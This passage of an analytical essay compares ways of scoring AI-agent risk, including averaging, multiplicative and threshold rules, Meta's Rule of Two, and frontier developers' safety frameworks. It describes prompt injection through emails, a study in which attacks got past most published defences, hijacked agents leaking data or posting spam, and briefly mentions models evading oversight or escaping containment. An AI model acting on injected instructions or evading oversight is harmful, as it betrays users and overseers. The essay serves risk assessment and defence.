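| Compromised library takes over the host | 5.0 | 9.4 | 7.7 | 9.7 |
| Attacker gradually changes an assistant's goal | 3.0 | 5.2 | 4.2 | 7.1 |

In all four cases, the new formula accounts for more of the increase than the new ratings do. The old formula scored the compromised library too low. The library gave an attacker complete control of the host, but the average brought its score down to 5.0 because the attack hardly used the agent's abilities. Losing control of a computer is just as bad when the agent on it is simple. OWASP thought at the time that the average "correctly moderates" the base score, but version 0.8 no longer lets low agency offset a severe flaw.

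The new formula is less useful for prioritizing these ten examples. Version 0.5 rated four as High, five as Medium and one as Low. Version 0.8 rates seven as Critical and three as High, and OWASP advises users to treat scores within a band as equivalent.

### A product inside a sum

*Recursive Governance*, a July 2026 paper on AI agents in finance, multiplies two factors and adds a third. Its materiality score, which measures how much an agent matters for risk management, is:

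R = 0.6 × (I × A) + 0.4 × T

Impact (I) is the greatest harm a wrong output could cause, from 1 to 10, and autonomy (A) runs from 1 to 5. The tool score (T) measures access to tools, up to a maximum of 20. Each tool adds 0.5 if it only reads internal data, 1 if it reads external data, 2.5 if it makes reversible changes, and 5 if it makes irreversible changes. For example, an agent that combines the risks of a portfolio has an impact of 9, an autonomy of 5 and a tool score of 12. Its total is 27 + 4.8 = 31.8, which puts it in tier 1, the strictest.

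Autonomy therefore multiplies the impact score but not the tool score. An agent that can make irreversible trades gets the same points for its trading tools whether or not a person approves each trade.

The cap on T helps keep a large number of read-only tools from inflating an agent's score. One agent in the paper's inventory indexes documents and has 60 such tools. Without the cap and the weights, it would score 32, more than a tier 2 agent that estimates the value of collateral (29). With them, it scores 9.2 and falls into tier 3.

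However, the paper also claims to prove that having many tools can never raise an agent's tier, which is not true in general. Tools can add up to 8 points, and tier 2 starts at 15.2, so they can't lift an agent out of tier 3 if the rest of its score is below 7.2. But an agent with an impact of 7 and an autonomy of 3 has 12.6 points before tools, and 13 read-only internal tools would add the 2.6 it needs to reach tier 2. Seven of the 17 agents in the paper's inventory would drop a tier without their tool points.

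The formula also relies heavily on human approval. If someone approves every action, autonomy is 1, and even an agent with the highest possible impact and tool scores gets only 6 + 8 = 14 points, which puts it in the least strict tier. That is reasonable only if the reviewers catch dangerous actions. The definition of impact also overlaps with autonomy and access. Its example of a 10 is an agent that can write directly to a trading system "with no human-in-the-loop confirmation", so an assessor who follows that example has already counted both before applying the formula.

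The paper's simulation doesn't test whether agents with higher materiality scores cause more harm, or whether impact and autonomy should be multiplied. It runs on synthetic data and makes one agent, which carries out trades, fail its safety check. The program then blocks the six agents that depend on it, directly or indirectly, and leaves the other ten running. The paper notes that the rule guarantees this outcome, because it blocks everything downstream of a failure. The program doesn't use the materiality score to decide which agents to block, so the simulation can show only that the code follows the rule.

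### Meta's Rule of Two

A product becomes a simple rule when each factor can only be 0 or 1, because the result is 1 only if every factor is 1. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) works this way. It aims to limit the damage from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent reads, such as an email or a web page. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

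- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- C: it can change state (for example, by altering files or records) or communicate externally

An agent that needs all three properties must be supervised, for example by a person who approves its actions. Autonomy is therefore a fourth factor, and the dangerous case is an unsupervised agent with all three.

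Meta's example is an assistant that manages a user's inbox. A spam email could contain an instruction to collect private messages and forward them to the attacker. The developer can block this attack with any one of three restrictions. The assistant could read email only from trusted senders, work without access to private data, or send messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked them.

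An agent's properties may also change during a session. It might browse the web without access to internal systems, then permanently give up external communication before getting access to them. If it has private data for half the session and external communication for the other half, the product of the two is zero at every moment. Multiplying their averages would give 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which is the same error as averaging across agents.

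Evidence from attacks on published defences supports treating untrustworthy input as a yes-or-no property instead of estimating how well a filter works. *New prompt injection papers* (Simon Willison, 2025) summarises an October 2025 study in which researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere attacked 12 published defences, adapting their methods to each one. The original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded against most of the defences, but the researchers got past most of them more than 90 percent of the time, and human attackers defeated all 12. If a determined attacker usually gets through, the probability of a successful injection is close to 1 for any agent that reads untrusted text.

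The rule extends the "lethal trifecta" from Willison (2025), *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. Willison warned against combining private data, untrusted content and external communication, because an attacker could then steal the data. Willison welcomed Meta's addition of state changes to the list, since hijacked agents can do damage besides leaking data.

But that addition also creates a problem. According to Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), Meta's diagram labels every pair of properties "Safe" and only the combination of all three "Danger". Willison later objected that an agent with untrustworthy inputs and the ability to change state can do harm even without access to private data or sensitive systems. For instance, a hijacked research agent might post spam or submit false reports through web forms.

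Willison is right because the rule uses one product to cover two kinds of harm. Stealing private data requires all three properties, but causing damage may require only A and C. Every agent with all three properties also has A and C, so an exception for that pair would turn the rule into "never combine A and C without supervision", and B would no longer matter. Willison acknowledged that an exception would undermine the rule's simplicity.

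Even yes-or-no properties need careful definitions. A commentary on Meta's post, also titled *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), asks whether changing state includes the agent's own internal state. The answer matters for agents with long-term memory, because an injected instruction saved in one session could affect the agent in the next, when the agent has different properties.

Meta says following the rule is not enough to make an agent secure. The rule doesn't address mistakes, hallucinations, excessive privileges, spam or help for attackers, and it isn't meant to prevent less serious results of prompt injection, such as misinformation in an answer. A design that follows it can still fail if a user approves a warning without reading it. Meta also expects the rule to fit some popular uses badly, such as agents that run in the background, where asking for approval is disruptive or ineffective.

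### Combining separate routes to harm

One way to address Willison's objection is to multiply the probabilities within each route to harm, then combine the routes with the any-one-suffices formula. Suppose that in a given month the inbox assistant has a 50 percent chance of receiving a malicious email. Such an email has a 40 percent chance of hijacking the assistant, and a hijacked assistant has a 50 percent chance of sending out private data. The chance of theft is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1. Suppose the assistant also has a 10 percent chance of sending a harmful message by mistake. If the theft and the mistake are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19.

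Removing the assistant's access to private data would eliminate the theft but not the mistakes, so the total would fall to 0.10. If a person checked outgoing messages and stopped 80 percent of each kind of harmful message, the total would fall to 1 − 0.98 × 0.98, or about 0.04.

Separating the routes also allows higher capability to lower the risk from one route and raise it from another. A more capable model may make fewer mistakes but do more damage once someone hijacks it. The three simple formulas cannot represent this, because each one raises the score whenever capability rises. However, someone has to list the routes and estimate the probabilities, and any route they overlook counts as zero risk.

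### Evidence that would decide between the formulas

A researcher could test which formula fits by varying autonomy, capability and access separately and counting the harmful outcomes. This is feasible because a developer can change how often an agent asks for approval, or which tools it has, without changing the model.

Suppose a researcher gives one model the same tasks under different conditions. With approval required and read-only access, 2 percent of runs cause harm. Removing approval raises this to 6 percent, and giving the agent write access instead raises it to 8 percent. The formulas then make different predictions for an agent with write access and no approval:

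| Formula | Calculation | Predicted harm |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2% + 4 points + 6 points | 12% |
| Product | 2% × 3 × 4 | 24% |
| Any one suffices | 1 − (0.94 × 0.92 / 0.98) | 11.8% |

When harm is rare, adding the factors and assuming that any one suffices give almost the same prediction, because two separate causes seldom produce harm in the same run. The experiment could easily distinguish either of them from the product, but distinguishing them from each other would take conditions in which harm is common. If the first three rates were 20, 50 and 60 percent, the sum would predict 90 percent, the any-one-suffices formula 75 percent, and the product an impossible 150 percent.

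The safest condition would need the most runs. At a 2 percent rate, 400 runs would produce only about eight harmful outcomes, so the multiplicative prediction, which multiplies that rate, would be very uncertain. Repeating the experiment with a second, more capable model would also test capability, and would raise the number of conditions from four to eight.

Records from real deployments can't easily replace such an experiment, because companies decide how much autonomy to allow partly based on what an agent can access. If they reserve full autonomy for agents with little access, few agents will have both full autonomy and extensive access, and the formulas disagree most about those agents.

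The researcher should also count thefts and mistakes separately, since they may follow different formulas. If agents that can't communicate externally never leak data, however autonomous they are, that would favour multiplying the factors for theft. Mistakes might still happen in every condition, and their rate could fall as the model improves.

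## When one extreme dimension is enough for danger

Averaging an agent's scores across several dimensions can hide an extreme score on one of them. *MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for supervising AI agents while they run. The system decides how closely to monitor each agent by averaging three dimensions of agency: autonomy, adaptability (how far the agent changes its behaviour in response to feedback) and continuity (how much it retains between sessions). An agent with the maximum for autonomy and zero for the other two scores 0.33 out of 1, the same as an agent with a third of the maximum on all three.

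### How the Agency-Risk Index hides extremes

This average, the Agency-Risk Index (ARI), has four criteria for each dimension. An assessor scores each criterion from 0 to 3:

ARI = (1/3) × Σ_d [(1/12) × Σ_c s_(d,c)]

Here s_(d,c) is the score for criterion c within dimension d. Since every dimension has four criteria, the index is the total of all twelve scores divided by 36. Agents with up to 9 points (0.25) have "basic agency", those with up to 18 (0.50) are "semi-agentic", those with up to 27 (0.75) are "highly capable", and those above 27 are "fully agentic". MI9 monitors agents in higher tiers more often and contains them more aggressively for the same violation.

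The two agents with a score of 0.33 have 12 points each, which puts both in the second-lowest tier. The first can set its own goals, delegate work to other agents and make every decision without approval. The second follows fixed plans of two or three steps and needs approval for external actions.

The first agent may not be possible, because an agent that constantly replans can hardly have a fixed strategy and no internal state. But even with two points each for adaptability and continuity, it would score only 16/36 = 0.44 and stay in the same tier. It would need seven of the 24 points available from those two dimensions to reach the next tier, and 16 to reach the top one.

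A simpler agent can score even lower. Suppose a company lets an agent make payments without approval, each in a single step with a single tool. The agent could get a 3 for decision authority and a 0 for everything else. Its total would be 3/36, or about 0.08, which is in the lowest tier. The index doesn't measure how large the payments are.

Wang, Singhal and colleagues chose equal weights because they think each dimension poses a distinct problem. Autonomy calls for controls on what the agent may do, adaptability for monitoring of its behaviour, and continuity for oversight of what it stores. They point out that a highly autonomous agent that can't adapt poses different risks from a highly adaptive agent without memory. That is a better argument for keeping three separate scores than for averaging them, because the average can give both agents the same number. Their evaluation tested the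 whole monitoring system, MI9, which detected 99.81% of violations across 1,033 synthetic scenarios. It didn't test whether the index puts agents in the right tiers.

### Rules that keep extremes visible

The table applies four alternatives to the average to the same three dimensions, with each level rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

| Autonomy, adaptability, continuity | Average | Highest level | Autonomy of at least 0.9? | Quadratic mean | Levels of at least 0.7 |
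|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.33 | 1 | yes | 0.58 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.33 | 1 | no | 0.58 | 1 |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | no | 0.33 | 0 |
| 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | no | 0.75 | 3 |

Using an agent's highest level on any dimension as its score works for flagging agents but is a poor way to rank those it flags. It catches both agents with a single extreme, but it ranks them above the agent with 0.75 on everything. It would also give an agent with the maximum on all three dimensions the same score as an agent with the maximum on one.

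A gate is a condition that settles the result regardless of the other levels. The gate in the table puts any agent with an autonomy of at least 0.9 in the top tier. It misses the agent that is extreme only in adaptability, because there is no gate for adaptability. But a designer can set each gate at a different level, or require two conditions together, such as high autonomy and access to payments. A gate can also lower an agent's tier. For example, a company could put every agent that can only observe its environment in the lowest tier.

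The quadratic mean is a compromise between the average and the highest level. It belongs to a family of means with an adjustable exponent p:

M_p = [(x_1^p + x_2^p + … + x_n^p) / n]^(1/p)

With p = 1, this is the ordinary average. As p increases, the largest level counts for more, and the result approaches that level. The agent with levels of 1, 0 and 0 scores 0.33 with p = 1, 0.58 with p = 2 and 0.90 with p = 10. No value of p is obviously right, and the effect of any given value depends on the number of dimensions. With p = 2, an agent with one level of 1 and eleven levels of 0 scores only 0.29.

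The geometric mean, which the Human Development Index uses, would make the problem worse. It lowers the score for imbalance, which makes sense when high levels are good. In a risk score, it would give the agent with levels of 1, 0 and 0 a zero. An imbalance penalty for risk has to raise the score instead, but the result can still be misleading. Suppose a designer adds the variance of the levels, divided by their average, to the average. The agent with levels of 1, 0 and 0 then scores 1. If its adaptability and continuity both rise to 0.2, its score falls to 0.77 because its profile is more even. A designer should therefore check that raising a level never lowers the score, unless there is reason to think it lowers the risk.

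Counting rules set a cut-off for each dimension and count how many an agent reaches. The economists Sabina Alkire and James Foster developed the best-known version to measure poverty. A household is deprived in schooling, drinking water or another indicator if it falls below the cut-off for that indicator. It counts as poor if its deprivations, which can have different weights, reach a second cut-off. The rule resembles a set of gates if one deprivation is enough, but it will miss most poor people if a household must be deprived in every indicator. The United Nations' global poverty index is in between, with ten indicators and a second cut-off of one third of the total weight.

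For AI agents, the second cut-off determines whether a counting rule catches a single extreme. If the rule requires two high levels, it misses both of the one-sided agents in the table. It is better at finding agents that are fairly high on several dimensions. The count also doesn't reflect how far an agent exceeds a cut-off, so 0.7 and 1 count the same.

Alkire and Foster's method also scores a whole group. Its main measure multiplies the share of people who are poor by the average share of dimensions in which those people are deprived. If 20 of a company's 100 agents reached the second cut-off, and those 20 exceeded an average of three of the four individual cut-offs, the score would be 0.20 × 0.75 = 0.15. The score would rise if one of the 20 exceeded another individual cut-off, even though the number of high-risk agents would stay the same.

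### What happens when any high score is enough

The TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC), by Liu and colleagues, rates an agent by its highest score on any of twelve dimensions, regardless of its average. A single 3 puts the agent in the high-risk tier, and if it has no 3, a single 2 puts it in the medium tier. An agent also falls in the high tier if it reaches the top of a separate five-level autonomy scale, where the user can only monitor it.

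Liu and colleagues applied the rule to a typical example of each of seven types of agent:

| Type of agent | Average | Dimensions with a 3 | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | 2.33 | 4 | high |
| Tool-using | 2.08 | 2 | high |
| Physical, such as a self-driving car | 1.92 | 4 | high |
| Decision support | 1.42 | 1 | high |
| Transaction | 1.25 | 0 | medium |
| Coding assistant (autocomplete only) | 1.17 | 0 | medium |
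| Knowledge assistant | 1.17 | 0 | medium |

The rule separates the agents into only two groups instead of three. Even the autocomplete tool gets a medium rating, although a programmer has to accept each suggestion. It scores 2 for both remembering the session and seeing confidential code. Elsewhere in the framework, Liu and colleagues say they expect this kind of tool to be low risk, so the rule seems stricter than they intended.

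Of the 531,441 possible profiles, one is low risk, 4,095 are medium and the remaining 99.2 percent are high. Real agents are not random draws from these profiles, but adding a dimension can move an agent into the high tier and cannot move it out.

An agent's tier can also depend on a single grade. The transaction agent in the example can make purchases and payments, yet it gets only a 1 for action authority, a grade for agents that only read or advise. The rubric gives a 3 for full authority to execute transactions. If an assessor gave the agent that 3, its average would rise only from 1.25 to 1.42, but its tier would change from medium to high. Five of the seven examples would then be in the high tier.

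Errors therefore tend to push agents into higher tiers. Suppose an agent should have no 3s, but each of its twelve grades has an independent 5 percent chance of being a 3 by mistake. The chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.95^12, or about 46 percent. A company that uses a highest-level rule should have a second person check any grade that decides the tier by itself.

Liu and colleagues argue that "no amount of low-risk properties should offset a single high-risk property". The decision-support agent, for example, is low on most dimensions and averages below 1.5, but it may handle regulated medical or financial data. Liu and colleagues anticipate the objection that ARC is too restrictive, and mention the speech technology that Britain's National Health Service adopted despite its high-risk features. They reply that an early warning gives developers time to build safeguards.

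But the reply doesn't explain why every extreme should lead to the same tier. High-risk agents may need outside validation, continuous monitoring, reports to regulators and board approval. A decision-support agent with sensitive data mainly needs strict limits on who can see the data, while a self-driving car needs a safe way to stop. If most of a company's agents end up in the top tier, its board will have less time for each. It would make more sense for each score of 3 to trigger controls for that problem, and to reserve board approval for certain combinations of scores.

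### When a low level should offset a high one

Whether one extreme should decide the result depends on how the dimensions lead to harm. If each can cause harm on its own, a low risk on one does not reduce the risk from another. Suppose an agent has a 20 percent chance of leaking data, a 1 percent chance of deleting files and a 1 percent chance of making a wrong payment. If these are independent, the chance of at least one is about 22 percent. The highest risk, 20 percent, is a good estimate of this, but the average is only about 7 percent.

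Scoring an agent by its highest level works less well when there are many moderate risks. An agent with five independent routes to harm, each with a 10 percent probability, has a 41 percent chance of causing at least one kind of harm. A highest-level rule would rank it as safer than the agent with the leak.

If harm requires several conditions together, a system can be extreme on one dimension and still be harmless. AlphaGo can affect only a simulated Go board, so raising its autonomy from 3 to 5 would not make it more dangerous, but would put it at the top of any ranking that scores systems by their highest level on any dimension. Such a ranking would also place the health-checking agents in Anthropic's data too high, because they are highly autonomous but can do little damage.

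Kasirzadeh and Gabriel similarly consider full autonomy undesirable unless the system's efficacy is wholly contained, it is robustly aligned and its capabilities are significantly limited. A company could turn this into a rule that puts every fully autonomous agent in the top tier unless it meets all three conditions. The containment would need testing, since Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also mention concerns that highly capable agents could escape the environments meant to confine them.

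A rule can combine both ideas by taking the lowest level within each route to harm, then the highest result across the routes. For example, suppose an unsupervised accident requires autonomy and efficacy, while misuse for a complicated scheme requires efficacy, goal complexity and generality:

| System | Highest level overall | Accident route | Misuse route | Higher of the two routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
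| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Waymo | 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 |

AlphaGo would still get a 1 even if its autonomy rose to 5. Waymo's narrow range gives it a low result on the misuse route but doesn't lower its result on the accident route. Comparing levels across dimensions assumes that a 3 means about the same on each. A designer can avoid that assumption by giving each dimension its own cut-off and checking whether a system meets all the cut-offs for a route.

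Adding harms together is appropriate when they have a common unit and only the total matters. If a shopping agent is expected to lose $9,000 a year through fraud and $1,000 through mistakes, a company that can absorb either loss has no reason to prefer an agent that loses $5,000 through each. This reasoning fails if one of the harms is a death or the release of medical records, which savings elsewhere can't undo.

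Averaging also makes sense when several ratings measure the same thing, because their errors partly cancel out. In the Agency-Risk Index, an agent's planning and its ability to coordinate tools might both reflect one underlying skill, while its decision authority depends on what people permit. A designer could average the planning and coordination ratings and keep decision authority separate, if the steps between levels are roughly equal.

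### Thresholds in developers' safety frameworks

Developers of the most advanced models mostly set separate thresholds for different kinds of severe harm instead of calculating an overall score. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, found dangerous-capability thresholds in most of the policies it compared. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers' frameworks cover similar risks but differ in their tiers and risk management. For example, xAI bases its thresholds on public benchmark scores.

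Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) requires a response when a model reaches any one of its thresholds. It sets "critical capability levels" for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and AI research and development. A model that reaches none of these levels needs no further measures under the framework. If a model reaches the level for cyberattacks, Google has to assess and reduce that risk before releasing it, even if the model knows little about biology.

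Within each category, though, several abilities may be necessary. Google identifies the main routes by which a model could cause severe harm and sets each critical level at the minimal set of capabilities required. It also has lower "tracked" levels for some risks, one of which requires both situational awareness, the ability to discover and use facts about the model's own deployment, and stealth, the ability to get around basic oversight. A model with plenty of one but not enough of the other would not reach that level. This has the same structure as a rule that scores each route by the model's lowest level among the abilities it requires, then takes the highest score across routes.

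Google recommends a security level of "2+" for models that reach the cyberattack threshold, level 3 for models that have substantially accelerated AI progress, and level 4 for models that could fully automate the work of any of its AI research teams. A high capability in one category is enough to trigger the process, but not to prohibit a release. When Google decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it can also consider how small the deployment is and whether competitors already offer similar models with weaker safeguards.

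OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, each with two thresholds, High and Critical. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online commentary, explains that a High rating for biology or cybersecurity requires security controls and safeguards against misuse, while a High rating for self-improvement requires only security controls. The framework did not yet specify the response to a Critical rating.

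That gap mattered in August 2026, when OpenAI found preliminary evidence that its model Astra might be Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how this evidence and a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face led OpenAI to slow its work. It paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, kept its largest planned training run on hold and began monitoring all use of Astra with tools. It estimated that the monitoring added roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covered. OpenAI also said it would revise the framework.

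OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September, confirmed both the rating, the first Critical one for any OpenAI model, and the resulting need for stronger safeguards. One category was therefore enough to require them. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, still assessed the three categories separately.

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists "long-range autonomy" as a research category, meaning that it could pose severe risks but doesn't yet meet the criteria for tracking. Autonomy matters mainly as part of the thresholds for other categories. For example, OpenAI describes a model with Critical cyber capabilities as able to find unknown flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A model would need both cyber expertise and autonomy to meet this description.

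Anthropic's approach has changed more. As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains, the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy matched capability levels to required safeguards, and Anthropic committed to pausing if it could not put them in place in time. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and introduced reports that quantify risk across all its deployed models. But the policy kept separate thresholds, and Anthropic (2026) revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons in version 3.3, from May.

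Separate thresholds also depend heavily on individual judgments. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for AI research, but acknowledged that ruling this out was becoming difficult and more subjective than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model instead of relying only on that decision. Separate thresholds can also miss a model that is just below several of them. Google's lower tracked levels partly address this, but only for the risks that have them.

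### Minimum levels in car safety ratings

Euro NCAP, a European programme that tests new cars, awards up to five stars. From 2009 to 2025, it scored cars in four areas: protection of adults, protection of children, protection of pedestrians and other vulnerable road users, and safety technology. Each star required a minimum percentage in every area. Because higher scores meant safer cars, the weakest area limited the rating, just as the highest level determines a risk tier.

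In 2017, the Fiat Punto scored 51 percent for adults, 43 percent for children, 52 percent for pedestrians and zero for safety technology. Its average was 36.5 percent, but it became the first car to get no stars. If the rating had used an average, Fiat could have gained as much by adding 20 points in adult protection as by adding 20 in safety technology. But the rating set a minimum for each category, so only adding safety technology could have earned the car a star.

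A single rating can also conceal the reason for a low score, as the Punto's did. An earlier version of the car had received five stars for adult protection in 2005, and the car had not become less safe in a crash. Its design had changed little, but Euro NCAP had made its tests harder and added new requirements. Buyers couldn't tell from the zero alone whether the car would collapse in a collision or merely lacked electronic aids, but Euro NCAP also published the four percentages.

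Euro NCAP's ratings are backed by better evidence than any agent-risk score. In 2010, Anders Kullgren, Anders Lie and Claes Tingvall compared the ratings with injuries in Swedish crashes and found that the risk of death was about two thirds lower in five-star cars than in two-star cars. The study used the older ratings for adult protection, so it supports the crash tests but not the later minimums for all four areas. To test those minimums, researchers would have to check whether they predict deaths and injuries, including those of pedestrians, better than a weighted average of the same scores. Researchers could make the same comparison for AI agents if companies kept each agent's level on every dimension, and not just its tier, alongside their incident records.

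## Where to set the cut-off

If a company uses a score only to rank its agents, a small error may do little harm, since an agent that should be fortieth in the queue for inspection might end up forty-third. When a cut-off decides whether a duty applies, the same error can wrongly impose or remove that duty. In the finance scheme described earlier, controls become mandatory at a score of 2.5. With equal weights, raising one of the four grades by one level adds 0.25, which is enough to make controls mandatory for an agent that scored 2.25.

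Suppose each grade below the maximum of 3 has a 10 percent chance of being one level too high. An agent whose correct grades are 3, 2, 2 and 2 should score 2.25, but it has a 27 percent chance of reaching the threshold by mistake. An agent whose correct grades are 2, 2, 1 and 1 would reach it only if all four grades were too high, which has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening. A second assessor's time is therefore better spent on agents near the threshold than on clear cases.

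A cut-off also treats similar agents differently. Agents that score 2.25 and 2.5 may differ by one level on one dimension, yet only the second is subject to the controls. Lowering the threshold to 2.25 would move the problem to agents that score 2.0 and 2.25. This unfairness is therefore a reason to ask whether there should be a definite line at all, but it doesn't help in choosing where to put one.

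### Rules and standards

A legislator could set a rule that requires extra controls for every agent that scores at least 2.5, or a standard that requires them for every agent that poses "an unreasonable risk". *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes the two by timing. Lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, while a court or regulator gives a standard its content afterwards. Rules usually cost more to create, but standards usually cost more to apply, both for people deciding what to do and for officials judging what they did.

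Whether a rule or a standard is cheaper therefore depends on the number of cases. If a rule costs $500,000 to write and $1,000 to apply to each agent, and a standard costs $50,000 to write and $10,000 to apply, the rule is cheaper for more than 50 agents. A regulator with thousands of similar agents has good reason to write a rule, but one with five unusual agents might do better with a standard. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to act as the law intends if they can find out cheaply what it requires. A developer can calculate a score before releasing an agent, but can only guess what a court will consider unreasonable.

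A rule set in advance fits some cases badly. *Rules and the Rule of Law* (Schauer, 1991) gives the example of a minimum driving age of 16, meant to keep irresponsible people from driving. The rule is over-inclusive because it bars some responsible 15-year-olds, and under-inclusive because it allows some reckless adults to drive. Similarly, a restaurant's "No dogs allowed" rule excludes a well-behaved guide dog but not bears or pigs.

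Any proxy for danger is likely to catch some harmless systems and miss some dangerous ones. For example, a cut-off based on autonomy would catch the health-checking agents in Anthropic's data and miss the chemical-handling ones. A rule that fits every known case may still fail in one that nobody imagined.

Schauer points out that a rule officials can ignore whenever it defeats its purpose is only a rule of thumb. Officials who follow a rule strictly apply it even when it gives the wrong answer. That can still be the better procedure, because officials who are free to make exceptions will get some of them wrong. If strict application leads to six mistakes in a thousand cases and free judgment leads to ten, Schauer sees nothing immoral in choosing strict application.

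The case for a definite cut-off therefore depends on who would decide without one. An independent expert might well judge an unusual agent more accurately than a crude score would, but a product manager with a launch date to meet might not.

### The cost of each kind of mistake

Suppose a company has 1,000 agents, of which 20 are dangerous, and is choosing between two cut-offs:

| | Low cut-off | High cut-off |
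|---|---|---|
| Dangerous agents caught | 18 | 12 |
| Dangerous agents missed | 2 | 8 |
| Harmless agents flagged | 196 | 49 |
| Share of flagged agents that are dangerous | 8% | 20% |

The last row, where the high cut-off looks better, leaves out the dangerous agents that the company misses. Lowering the cut-off catches six more dangerous agents and flags 147 more harmless ones. The low cut-off therefore costs less if missing a dangerous agent costs more than 147 / 6 = 24.5 times as much as a false alarm. If unnecessary controls cost $10,000 per agent, the low cut-off costs less only if controls would have prevented an average of more than $245,000 in harm per missed agent.

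The company could also control none of its agents, or all of them. Controlling none is best if a miss is less than about four times as bad as a false alarm (49 / 12). Controlling all of them is best if a miss is more than 392 times as bad, because catching the last two dangerous agents means flagging another 784 harmless ones.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) treats the balance between misses and false alarms as a value judgment. An incident record may help a company estimate the harm from a miss, but it can't determine how much money a death or a leak of medical records is worth.

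The answer also depends on how many agents are dangerous. If both cut-offs keep the same error rates, the ratio at which they cost the same is:

break-even ratio = (0.15 × harmless agents) / (0.30 × dangerous agents)

Here 0.15 is the extra share of harmless agents that the low cut-off flags, and 0.30 is the extra share of dangerous agents that it catches.

| Dangerous agents per 1,000 | Break-even ratio |
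|---|---|
| 5 | 99.5 |
| 10 | 49.5 |
| 20 | 24.5 |
| 50 | 9.5 |
| 100 | 4.5 |

If a bank considers missing one dangerous agent as bad as 30 false alarms, it should choose the low cut-off when 20 of its agents are dangerous and the high one when only 10 are. It therefore can't safely copy the cut-off of a bank with a different mix of agents, even if both use the same score and care equally about harm.

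Usually nobody knows the number of dangerous agents. Suppose the bank thinks 5 and 35 are equally likely. The expected cost of each cut-off changes by a fixed amount for every additional dangerous agent, so only the average number matters. That average is 20, so the break-even ratio is still 24.5. Averaging the break-even ratios for 5 and 35 agents, which are 99.5 and 13.8, would give the wrong answer of 57.

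Uncertainty does make further investigation more valuable. At a ratio of 30, the low cut-off has an expected loss equal to 256 false alarms. If the bank could first learn the true number of dangerous agents, it would use the high cut-off if there were 5 and the low one if there were 35, and its expected loss would fall to 204. An audit that revealed the number would therefore be worth up to 52 false alarms. The catch rates are also worth checking, because if the low cut-off caught only three more dangerous agents than the high one, instead of six, the break-even ratio would double to 49.

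### Ways to soften the line

Several tiers can help when the evidence is weakest for mid-range scores. In the example, 153 agents fall between the two cut-offs, and six of them are dangerous. Suppose the company reviews each of these agents at a fifth of the cost of a false alarm, and the reviewers find five of the six dangerous agents but wrongly restrict 15 harmless ones. Across all agents, the company would then have 3 misses and 64 false alarms, and the reviews would cost as much as another 31 false alarms. The total cost is lower than with either single cut-off if a miss costs as much as about 9 to 101 false alarms.

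Many industries use two thresholds in a similar way. In the British nuclear industry, according to Koessler and colleagues, the risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between those limits, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which typically means reducing it until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Critics find this vague, so the middle tier brings back some of the uncertainty of a standard, but only for cases that fall there.

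A margin allows for measurement error. If the errors in a score follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, an agent whose true score is exactly 2.5 has an even chance of falling below a cut-off of 2.5. Lowering the cut-off to 2.3 reduces the chance of missing that agent to about 2 percent. It also causes more false alarms, so a margin on this side makes sense only when misses are worse than false alarms.

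A safety margin below a threshold is hard to use if nobody can measure how far a model is from that threshold. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company keep its existing safeguards if a model was "sufficiently far away" from the next threshold. The first version had called for a sixfold buffer in scale, but Anthropic later said that its techniques could not predict such a buffer with confidence and that it had relied on observations and rough predictions instead.

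Setting a higher score for entering a tier than for leaving it keeps an agent near the cut-off from repeatedly switching tiers. If an agent's score alternates between 2.4 and 2.6 every quarter, a single threshold of 2.5 would keep switching its controls on and off. If the controls start at 2.5 but end only below 2.2, they stay on. The drawback is that two agents with a score of 2.3 can have different controls because one of them used to score higher.

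Thresholds also need revision as systems and evidence change. In March 2025, Anthropic split its thresholds for AI research into two levels, one for automating entry-level research and one for dramatically accelerating progress. It replaced them with a single threshold in February 2026. In April, it clarified that doubling the rate of progress meant doubling the rate of progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. The two could be very different, since doubling research effort may not double progress.

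The danger is that a company will revise a threshold because it is about to cross it. Schauer argues that rules divide power between those who make them and those who apply them. If an institution can set a rule aside whenever it thinks the rule's purpose requires it, the rule doesn't bind it. Approval by someone outside the company helps, as do fixed dates for revision. Anthropic's 2025 policy used an event rather than a date, committing the company to re-evaluate its thresholds whenever it moved to stronger safeguards.

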